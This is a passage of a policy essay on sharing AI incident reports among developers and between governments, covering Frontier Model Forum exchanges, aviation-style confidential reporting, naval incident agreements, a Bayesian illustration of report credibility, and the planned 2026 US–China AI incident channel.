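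Aviation also has separate investigators. *Beyond Training* argues that unless operators, regulators and investigators are independent of one another, operators tend to suppress reports or regulators tend to politicise them. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) notes that AI incident databases have no equivalent of aviation's specialist investigation teams. A company's own account of why its model failed may therefore be the only one.

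### What developers exchange now

The Frontier Model Forum runs the main information exchange between competitors. In March 2025, all its member firms signed a voluntary agreement to share information, announced in *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. In May 2026, the Forum listed its members as Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The list did not include xAI or any Chinese developers.

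Members can share three kinds of information:

- vulnerabilities, such as jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past a model's safeguards
- threats, such as signs that somebody is trying to steal or manipulate a model
- "capabilities of concern", such as an ability to help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, or to act autonomously

Recipients may use the information only for listed safety and security purposes, such as improving safeguards, testing models and planning for incidents. The Forum also set up legal and technical arrangements to protect intellectual property and to comply with antitrust law, which is a concern whenever competitors exchange information.

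The agreement relies on contracts among known companies rather than on anonymity, which seems sensible given how few companies there are. It also covers dangerous capabilities, the most commercially sensitive of the topics raised at the 2023 workshop. But it has no separate category for accidents, so an incident in which an agent deleted a customer's files through a simple misunderstanding might not qualify, even if other developers could learn from it.

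The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum later stated that the first year had led to "concrete safety and security improvements" at member firms. Neither document gives enough detail for outsiders to judge how much members hold back. The examples suggest that members mostly share attacks and defences, which is less damaging to them than admitting their own mistakes.

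Developers seem to share information most easily when they face a common opponent. According to a blog post, *Frontier Model Forum: AI Geopolitical Risk Just Got Real*, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google said in April 2026 that they were using the Frontier Model Forum to exchange methods for detecting Chinese companies that copy their models by training on the outputs. Each company had a direct commercial interest in stopping the copying, so the free-rider problem was much smaller.

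US government channels focus on cybersecurity. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2025) published a playbook for companies that want to share AI-related cyber incidents and vulnerabilities voluntarily. The White House ordered an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center (AI-ISAC) the same year, but in February 2026 a CISA official described only an "ongoing policy dialogue" and gave no completion date (Nextgov, *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says*, 2026). In July 2026 the White House announced a group in which AI developers and providers of essential services would share information on vulnerabilities (Claims Journal, *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says*, 2026).

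Liability remains a problem even in this better-established field. The Department of Homeland Security has replaced an older council in which companies could discuss threats to critical infrastructure without antitrust or regulatory risk. The new council's charter leaves out that protection, according to Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants*.

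None of these arrangements is an AI equivalent of ASRS. Sidhu and colleagues found in July 2026 that AI had no widely adopted system for tracking near misses, although other high-risk industries routinely track them to detect problems.

### Proposals for an intermediary

Several recent proposals would fill part of the gap. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommends an incident reporting system open to developers and to the businesses and people who use their models. It cites the Aviation Safety Reporting System as an example of confidential reporting. Including users would help because they have much less to lose by reporting an incident than developers do.

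Longpre and colleagues propose something similar for outside researchers who find flaws. Researchers would use a standard report form, companies would promise not to punish or sue those who followed agreed rules, and a coordination centre would pass the report to every developer whose models might share the flaw. This is close to how a CERT works. The scheme would not reveal failures that only a company's own staff can see.

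Other plans come from industry and the security world. In August, the Open Secure AI Alliance announced plans for a Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). The alliance had more than 120 members, according to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026). *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* (Muncaster, 2026) describes the exchange as a way to share intelligence on threats involving AI agents. *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (Hersman, 2026) argues for an AI threat fusion centre, named after the offices where US agencies pool intelligence. Both plans seem better suited to reports about attackers than to a company's reports of its own mistakes.

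Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have also planned a standards body without government oversight, which they hoped to launch by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, reports that the companies modelled it on FINRA, the US brokerage industry's self-regulator. FINRA can fine and expel its members. A body with such powers could penalize developers that don't report, as the illustration requires, but it should not also receive confidential reports, for the same reason that the FAA gave that job to NASA.

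### Confidentiality and the public

Confidential schemes can also hide failures from people who have a right to know. A warning shared only among six companies doesn't reach a customer choosing a model or a legislator deciding whether to regulate one. A commenter in the online discussion *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem* complained that the Forum's full agreement is not public, so outsiders can't tell whether or how it is enforced. The same commenter thought private channels could still be useful, because a company's lawyers might let it share safety research with other laboratories even when they would not allow full publication.

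The disagreement extends to near misses. The Frontier Model Forum wants to leave most of them to voluntary sharing, and warns that companies will share less if sharing triggers a legal duty to report. Its members have an interest in this position because they would bear the burden of any wider duty, and low participation in other voluntary schemes is a reason to doubt it. In work for Georgetown University that Sidhu and colleagues discuss, Dixon and Frase argue that reporting should be mandatory for all incidents and near misses.

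Aviation strikes a good compromise by treating accidents and near misses differently. The ASRS waiver does not cover accidents, and public investigators publish their findings about them. For near misses, the identity of whoever made the mistake is confidential, but anyone can search the database of what happened. An AI scheme could likewise require public reports of serious harm and let developers report near misses in confidence to an intermediary, provided that the intermediary published the lessons.

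With so few developers, the intermediary would sometimes have to publish less than NASA does. It could still release annual figures on how many reports it received, how many led to a fix and how long the fixes took. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) applies a similar test to governments, assessing both whether they have an official reporting channel and whether they have published records of specific incidents they received or handled.

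## How one state would warn another

Even if developers reported every incident to their own government, officials would still have to decide whether to tell a rival state, and the rival would have to decide whether to believe them. Navies dealt with a similar problem during the Cold War. Shoker and colleagues cite a proposal on incidents between states that builds on what those navies did.

### Rules for military machines

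Horowitz and Scharre (2021) proposed an "international autonomous incidents agreement" in *AI and International Stability*, a report for the Center for a New American Security. The agreement would cover military systems with some autonomy, especially aircraft and ships. Rival forces often meet in disputed waters, where a human captain can follow an order as loose as "defend our territorial claims, but don't start a war". Horowitz and Scharre argued that no machine could understand such an order. Current language models can interpret it, so that part of the argument is out of date. But a captain who sees a rival's drone boat turn towards the ship still can't tell whether anyone ordered the turn.

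The agreement would set "rules of the road" for how these machines behave near one another. States would also share information about plans to deploy them in disputed areas, and their militaries would consult when questions arose, perhaps over a hotline during an incident. The agreement would not have to be legally binding, but Horowitz and Scharre think states would probably need to write it down so that everyone knew what to expect. Rules about behaviour are easier to verify than limits on software, because other countries can watch how a drone moves but can't inspect its code.

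States are more likely to follow a rule if breaking it hurts them. An army that refuses to take prisoners, for example, gives its enemies a reason to fight to the end. Navies had the opposite incentive with submarines in the First World War. The old rules on attacking ships required submarines to surface, which made them easy targets, so navies turned to unrestricted submarine warfare. The owner of an autonomous vessel could be similarly tempted to break a rule on keeping a safe distance if following it meant losing track of an enemy submarine.

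The proposal is modeled mainly on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union. The agreement required warships to keep well clear of one another and barred them from simulating attacks, for instance by aiming guns at a passing ship. Each side had to give notice, normally three to five days ahead, of actions on the high seas that would endanger ships or aircraft. The agreement also included a small incident-sharing scheme, in which the two navies agreed to exchange information about collisions and other incidents through their naval attachés.

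The evidence that the agreement worked is weaker than its reputation suggests. Horowitz and Scharre refer only to its "perceived success". Horowitz (2026) writes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that the agreement reduced the risk of accidental conflict, "albeit mildly". The effect is hard to measure because nobody knows which collisions would otherwise have led to fighting.

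Similar agreements between the United States and China have a more doubtful record. The two countries signed one on maritime consultation in 1998 and another on air and sea encounters in 2014, but Horowitz and Scharre note that incidents continued. There might have been more without the agreements.

Horowitz still favours an autonomous incidents agreement. His 2026 version would be a forum for sharing information about the deployment of military systems that use machine learning, and could build on existing US–China talks about incidents at sea. He expects it to work best in peacetime. He also points out that it is hard to show that an incident caused by software was an accident, and that any information a state discloses could help its rival build more reliable, and therefore more effective, weapons.

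Incidents involving foundation models would be even harder to cover with rules of the road. Both sides can see a drone boat, but an AI agent inside a computer network may leave only ambiguous traces. A private company may have built the agent, and a criminal may be running it. The victim state would therefore have to rely much more on what the other government told it.

### Would the rival believe a report? An illustration

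Suppose that an AI agent from state A disrupts a network in state B, and that B at first thinks an accident and an attack equally likely. A reports 80% of its accidents, but it also passes off 20% of its attacks as accidents. (The numbers are invented.)

Bayes' rule is a formula for updating a belief in the light of new evidence. Out of 100 such disruptions, B would expect 50 accidents and 50 attacks. A would report 40 of the accidents and pass off 10 of the attacks. B would therefore receive 50 reports, 40 of them true, so a report should raise its belief in an accident from 50% to 80%:

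(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8

If A passes off 60% of its attacks as accidents, B would receive 40 true reports and 30 false ones. A report would then raise B's belief that an incident was an accident to only about 57%.

The table adds two cases in which B is already suspicious, as it might be during a crisis, and shows what B should believe if it hears nothing. In every case, A reports 80% of its accidents.

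| B's initial belief in an accident | Attacks that A passes off as accidents | Belief after a report | Belief after silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20% | 80% | 20% |
| 50% | 60% | 57% | 33% |
| 10% | 20% | 31% | 3% |
| 10% | 60% | 13% | 5% |

In a crisis, the same honest report that would reassure B in peacetime leaves it thinking an attack is more likely than not. This supports Horowitz's view that an agreement would work best in peacetime, although a crisis is when states would need it most.

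A channel also makes silence more suspicious. Without one, B's estimate would have stayed at 50%. Once A has a habit of reporting accidents, an accident it fails to report looks much more like an attack. This gives A a reason to keep reporting, but it also makes joining risky, particularly for a government that may not hear about its own companies' accidents in time to report them.

A would make its reports more credible by lying less often than by reporting more of its accidents. If A reported every accident but still passed off 20% of its attacks as accidents, a report would raise B's belief that an incident was an accident from 50% to 83%. If A kept reporting 80% of its accidents but passed off only 10% of its attacks, a report would raise that belief to 89%.

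A could support its report with evidence such as the agent's logs, so that B doesn't have to rely on A's reputation alone. Suppose B's experts would find the logs convincing after 90% of the accidents that A reported, but after only 30% of the attacks that A passed off as accidents. Even if A passed off 60% of its attacks this way, a report with convincing logs would bring B's belief that the incident was an accident back up to 80%. The drawback is the one Horowitz identifies, because B could also learn from detailed logs what the agent can do and how A's engineers control it.

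A state can also make its report more believable by giving up whatever an attack would have gained. It could shut the agent down, tell B how to block it and help repair the network. An attacker would be reluctant to do any of this while the attack was still useful. The 1971 US–Soviet agreement on nuclear accidents included a similar promise to try to make the weapon harmless. A warning sent before B notices the damage would also be more convincing than an explanation sent after B complains.

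Some of this depends on A knowing what happened, and it may not. In 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing 290 civilians. By Shoker and colleagues' account, the ship's Aegis combat system first identified the airliner as a military aircraft and later corrected itself, but the crew went with the first reading. The commander of a nearby ship had correctly judged the plane to be civilian, but he trusted Aegis more than himself and did not pass on his view. A government explaining such an event within the hour could easily give an honest but wrong account.

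### An unanswered call

A warning also has to reach somebody willing to receive it. In February 2023 a Chinese balloon crossed the United States. China's foreign ministry said it was a civilian airship blown off course, but the US government did not believe this. When US Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin tried to use the military hotline, the People's Liberation Army refused to take the call.

Shoker and colleagues collect several explanations that researchers gave at the time. One was that the PLA saw confidence-building measures and transparency as a disadvantage, and as a way to normalize "increasingly brazen behavior." On this view, a hotline lets the other side take more risks because it can phone afterwards. Another researcher said that the US military emphasizes avoiding escalation, while people in the Chinese system mainly try to avoid being blamed for a mistake. An officer in that system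 might also not want to take an unwelcome message to the leadership.

These explanations imply different remedies. Written messages and standing instructions might help a duty officer who is afraid of blame, because they would make receiving a notice routine. They would not address a belief that hotlines encourage recklessness. Shoker and colleagues conclude that hotlines may work only if the parties have similar views of the risks and both believe that such measures reduce them. They suggest that incident sharing and joint exercises could help create that common view.

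*Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* warns that hotlines become more complicated with three major military powers, because one could exploit crisis communication between the other two. AI-generated voices and documents might make this easier, so an incident channel would need a reliable way to prove who sent a message.

### The US–China notification channel

The United States and China have since agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI at a summit in Beijing in May 2026. The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) called the planned follow-up the first US–China dialogue on AI under the Trump administration.

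On 20 September, just after meeting Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced that the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. According to the Associated Press's *Bessent: US proposes AI incident alert system in talks with China* (2026), Bessent wanted more transparency between the world's two leading AI powers, while China's state news agency, Xinhua, mentioned only issues "relating to AI". Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that the talks had left out US export controls on chips and that Beijing had not said whether it accepted the proposal.

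It accepted within the week. Late on 25 September, the White House published a fact sheet on Xi's state visit, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel* (2026) reports that the White House announced a dialogue on AI, a communication channel for incidents and another round of talks by November.

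The Chinese version matches on the main points. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists an AI Dialogue on risks and benefits, with an exchange in November, and "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents". The White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", according to *US, China agree on AI incident channel* (2026). The two militaries also agreed to conclude a separate memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

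Bessent returned to the subject in a speech in New York on 10 November, which the Treasury released. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that the dialogue would include sharing methods for testing models and a direct alert channel for serious incidents. Covering the event for Xinhua, Shi and Liu (2026) report in *U.S. officials, experts urge continued efforts toward steady, constructive relations with China* that Bessent said the countries were still establishing the dialogue. He also warned that "our interests will not always coincide". *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the dialogue involves no commitment to slow AI development.

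Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, reports that Trump said there was agreement on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. China's account of the meeting called for keeping AI "always under human control". Bessent said the leaders had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks mentioned this.

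As of early December 2026, the alert channel is an agreed plan, and neither government appears to have announced that it is working. No AI incident is publicly known to have tested it. There is no evidence that the 2023 workshop led to the plan. Governments have used hotlines and accident notices for decades, so officials could easily have reached the same idea without reading the proceedings.

### What the two governments have not specified

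The public statements omit most of what a duty officer would need to know. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted two days before the Shenzhen meeting that the statements did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

They don't define what should trigger an alert either. Bessent has spoken of incidents that could affect national security and of "serious" incidents, while Xinhua's list has only "AI incidents". Official definitions of an AI incident differ. The two governments need to share a threshold, though keeping it secret could be sensible if attackers could use a public one to work out how much they could do without setting off an alert. Otherwise, if a criminal used a Chinese model to shut down an American hospital, Washington might expect a warning about what Beijing regarded as an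 ordinary crime.

The choice of operator matters because economic officials negotiated the channel, and finance ministries do not normally investigate runaway AI agents. The planned military memorandum could create a second line, and it is unclear which of the two would carry a warning about a military AI system. A warning could arrive late if the two states expected it on different lines.

It is also unclear what either side must do after an alert. The recipient might only have to acknowledge it, or might have to hold off retaliating while the sender investigates. The sender might have to stop the system, as in the 1971 agreement, or hand over evidence. Without such duties, the recipient would have little more than the sender's word, which in the illustration was worth only seven percentage points when the sender often lied.

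The biggest gap is probably the role of companies. Neither government has explained how a developer's report would get into the channel, and California's usual 15-day deadline would be far too slow for a warning. Some developers, including several in China, also publish their models' weights, the files needed to run them. These developers may not know that somebody is using their model in an attack, and may have no way to stop it.

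A channel between two governments also leaves out every other country, even though an agent that spreads through computer networks could do its worst damage in a third country. In 2024, delegates convened by the UN's disarmament research institute discussed a signalling mechanism that more states could use. It would reach more of the countries at risk, but they would have to agree on a threshold, and patchy reporting under the Biological Weapons Convention suggests that many might not keep using it. Starting with two countries is easier. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, told the Associated Press that the US–China mechanism "sets a precedent that other countries may follow".

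### Is the channel worth having?

Supporters of the channel mostly argue that the two countries should get used to talking before they need to. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), of the American Institute for Security and Technology, argue this in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking*. Senior Colonel Zhou Bo of the PLA called for US–China confidence-building measures on military AI in February 2020, using the Incidents at Sea Agreement as his example. Wang Zichen, of the Beijing think tank Center for China and Globalization, told the Associated Press (*China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026) that working-level contacts and crisis mechanisms could make relations more durable than the two leaders' friendship alone.

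The sceptics have grounds for caution. In *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* (2026), a forum from Stanford's DigiChina, specialists analysed the "uncertain promise" of the May summit's new channels for dialogue. One of them, the sociologist Junmin Wang, called the summit "almost unfruitful" on science and technology. Trump has resisted calls to slow AI development because he thinks a slowdown would help China catch up, so Beijing has reason to wonder how much his government would disclose about an American model's failure.

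Chinese suspicion of American motives is as much of an obstacle. Asia Times (2026) reported in July that Chinese state media and commentators thought Washington had asked for AI talks because it feared China was pulling ahead, and that they expected it to tighten controls on Chinese AI whatever the outcome. An official who believes this may treat an American incident report as an attempt to extract information or to excuse an operation that went wrong. In terms of the illustration, that official thinks the share of attacks the United States passes off as accidents is closer to 60% than 20%.

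The channel is still worth setting up, because it costs little and neither country has to slow its AI development to use it. But it will be of limited use if its first message is about a serious incident. The two governments could begin by sending notices about minor incidents that the other can verify, and by holding unannounced drills to find out whether anyone answers.
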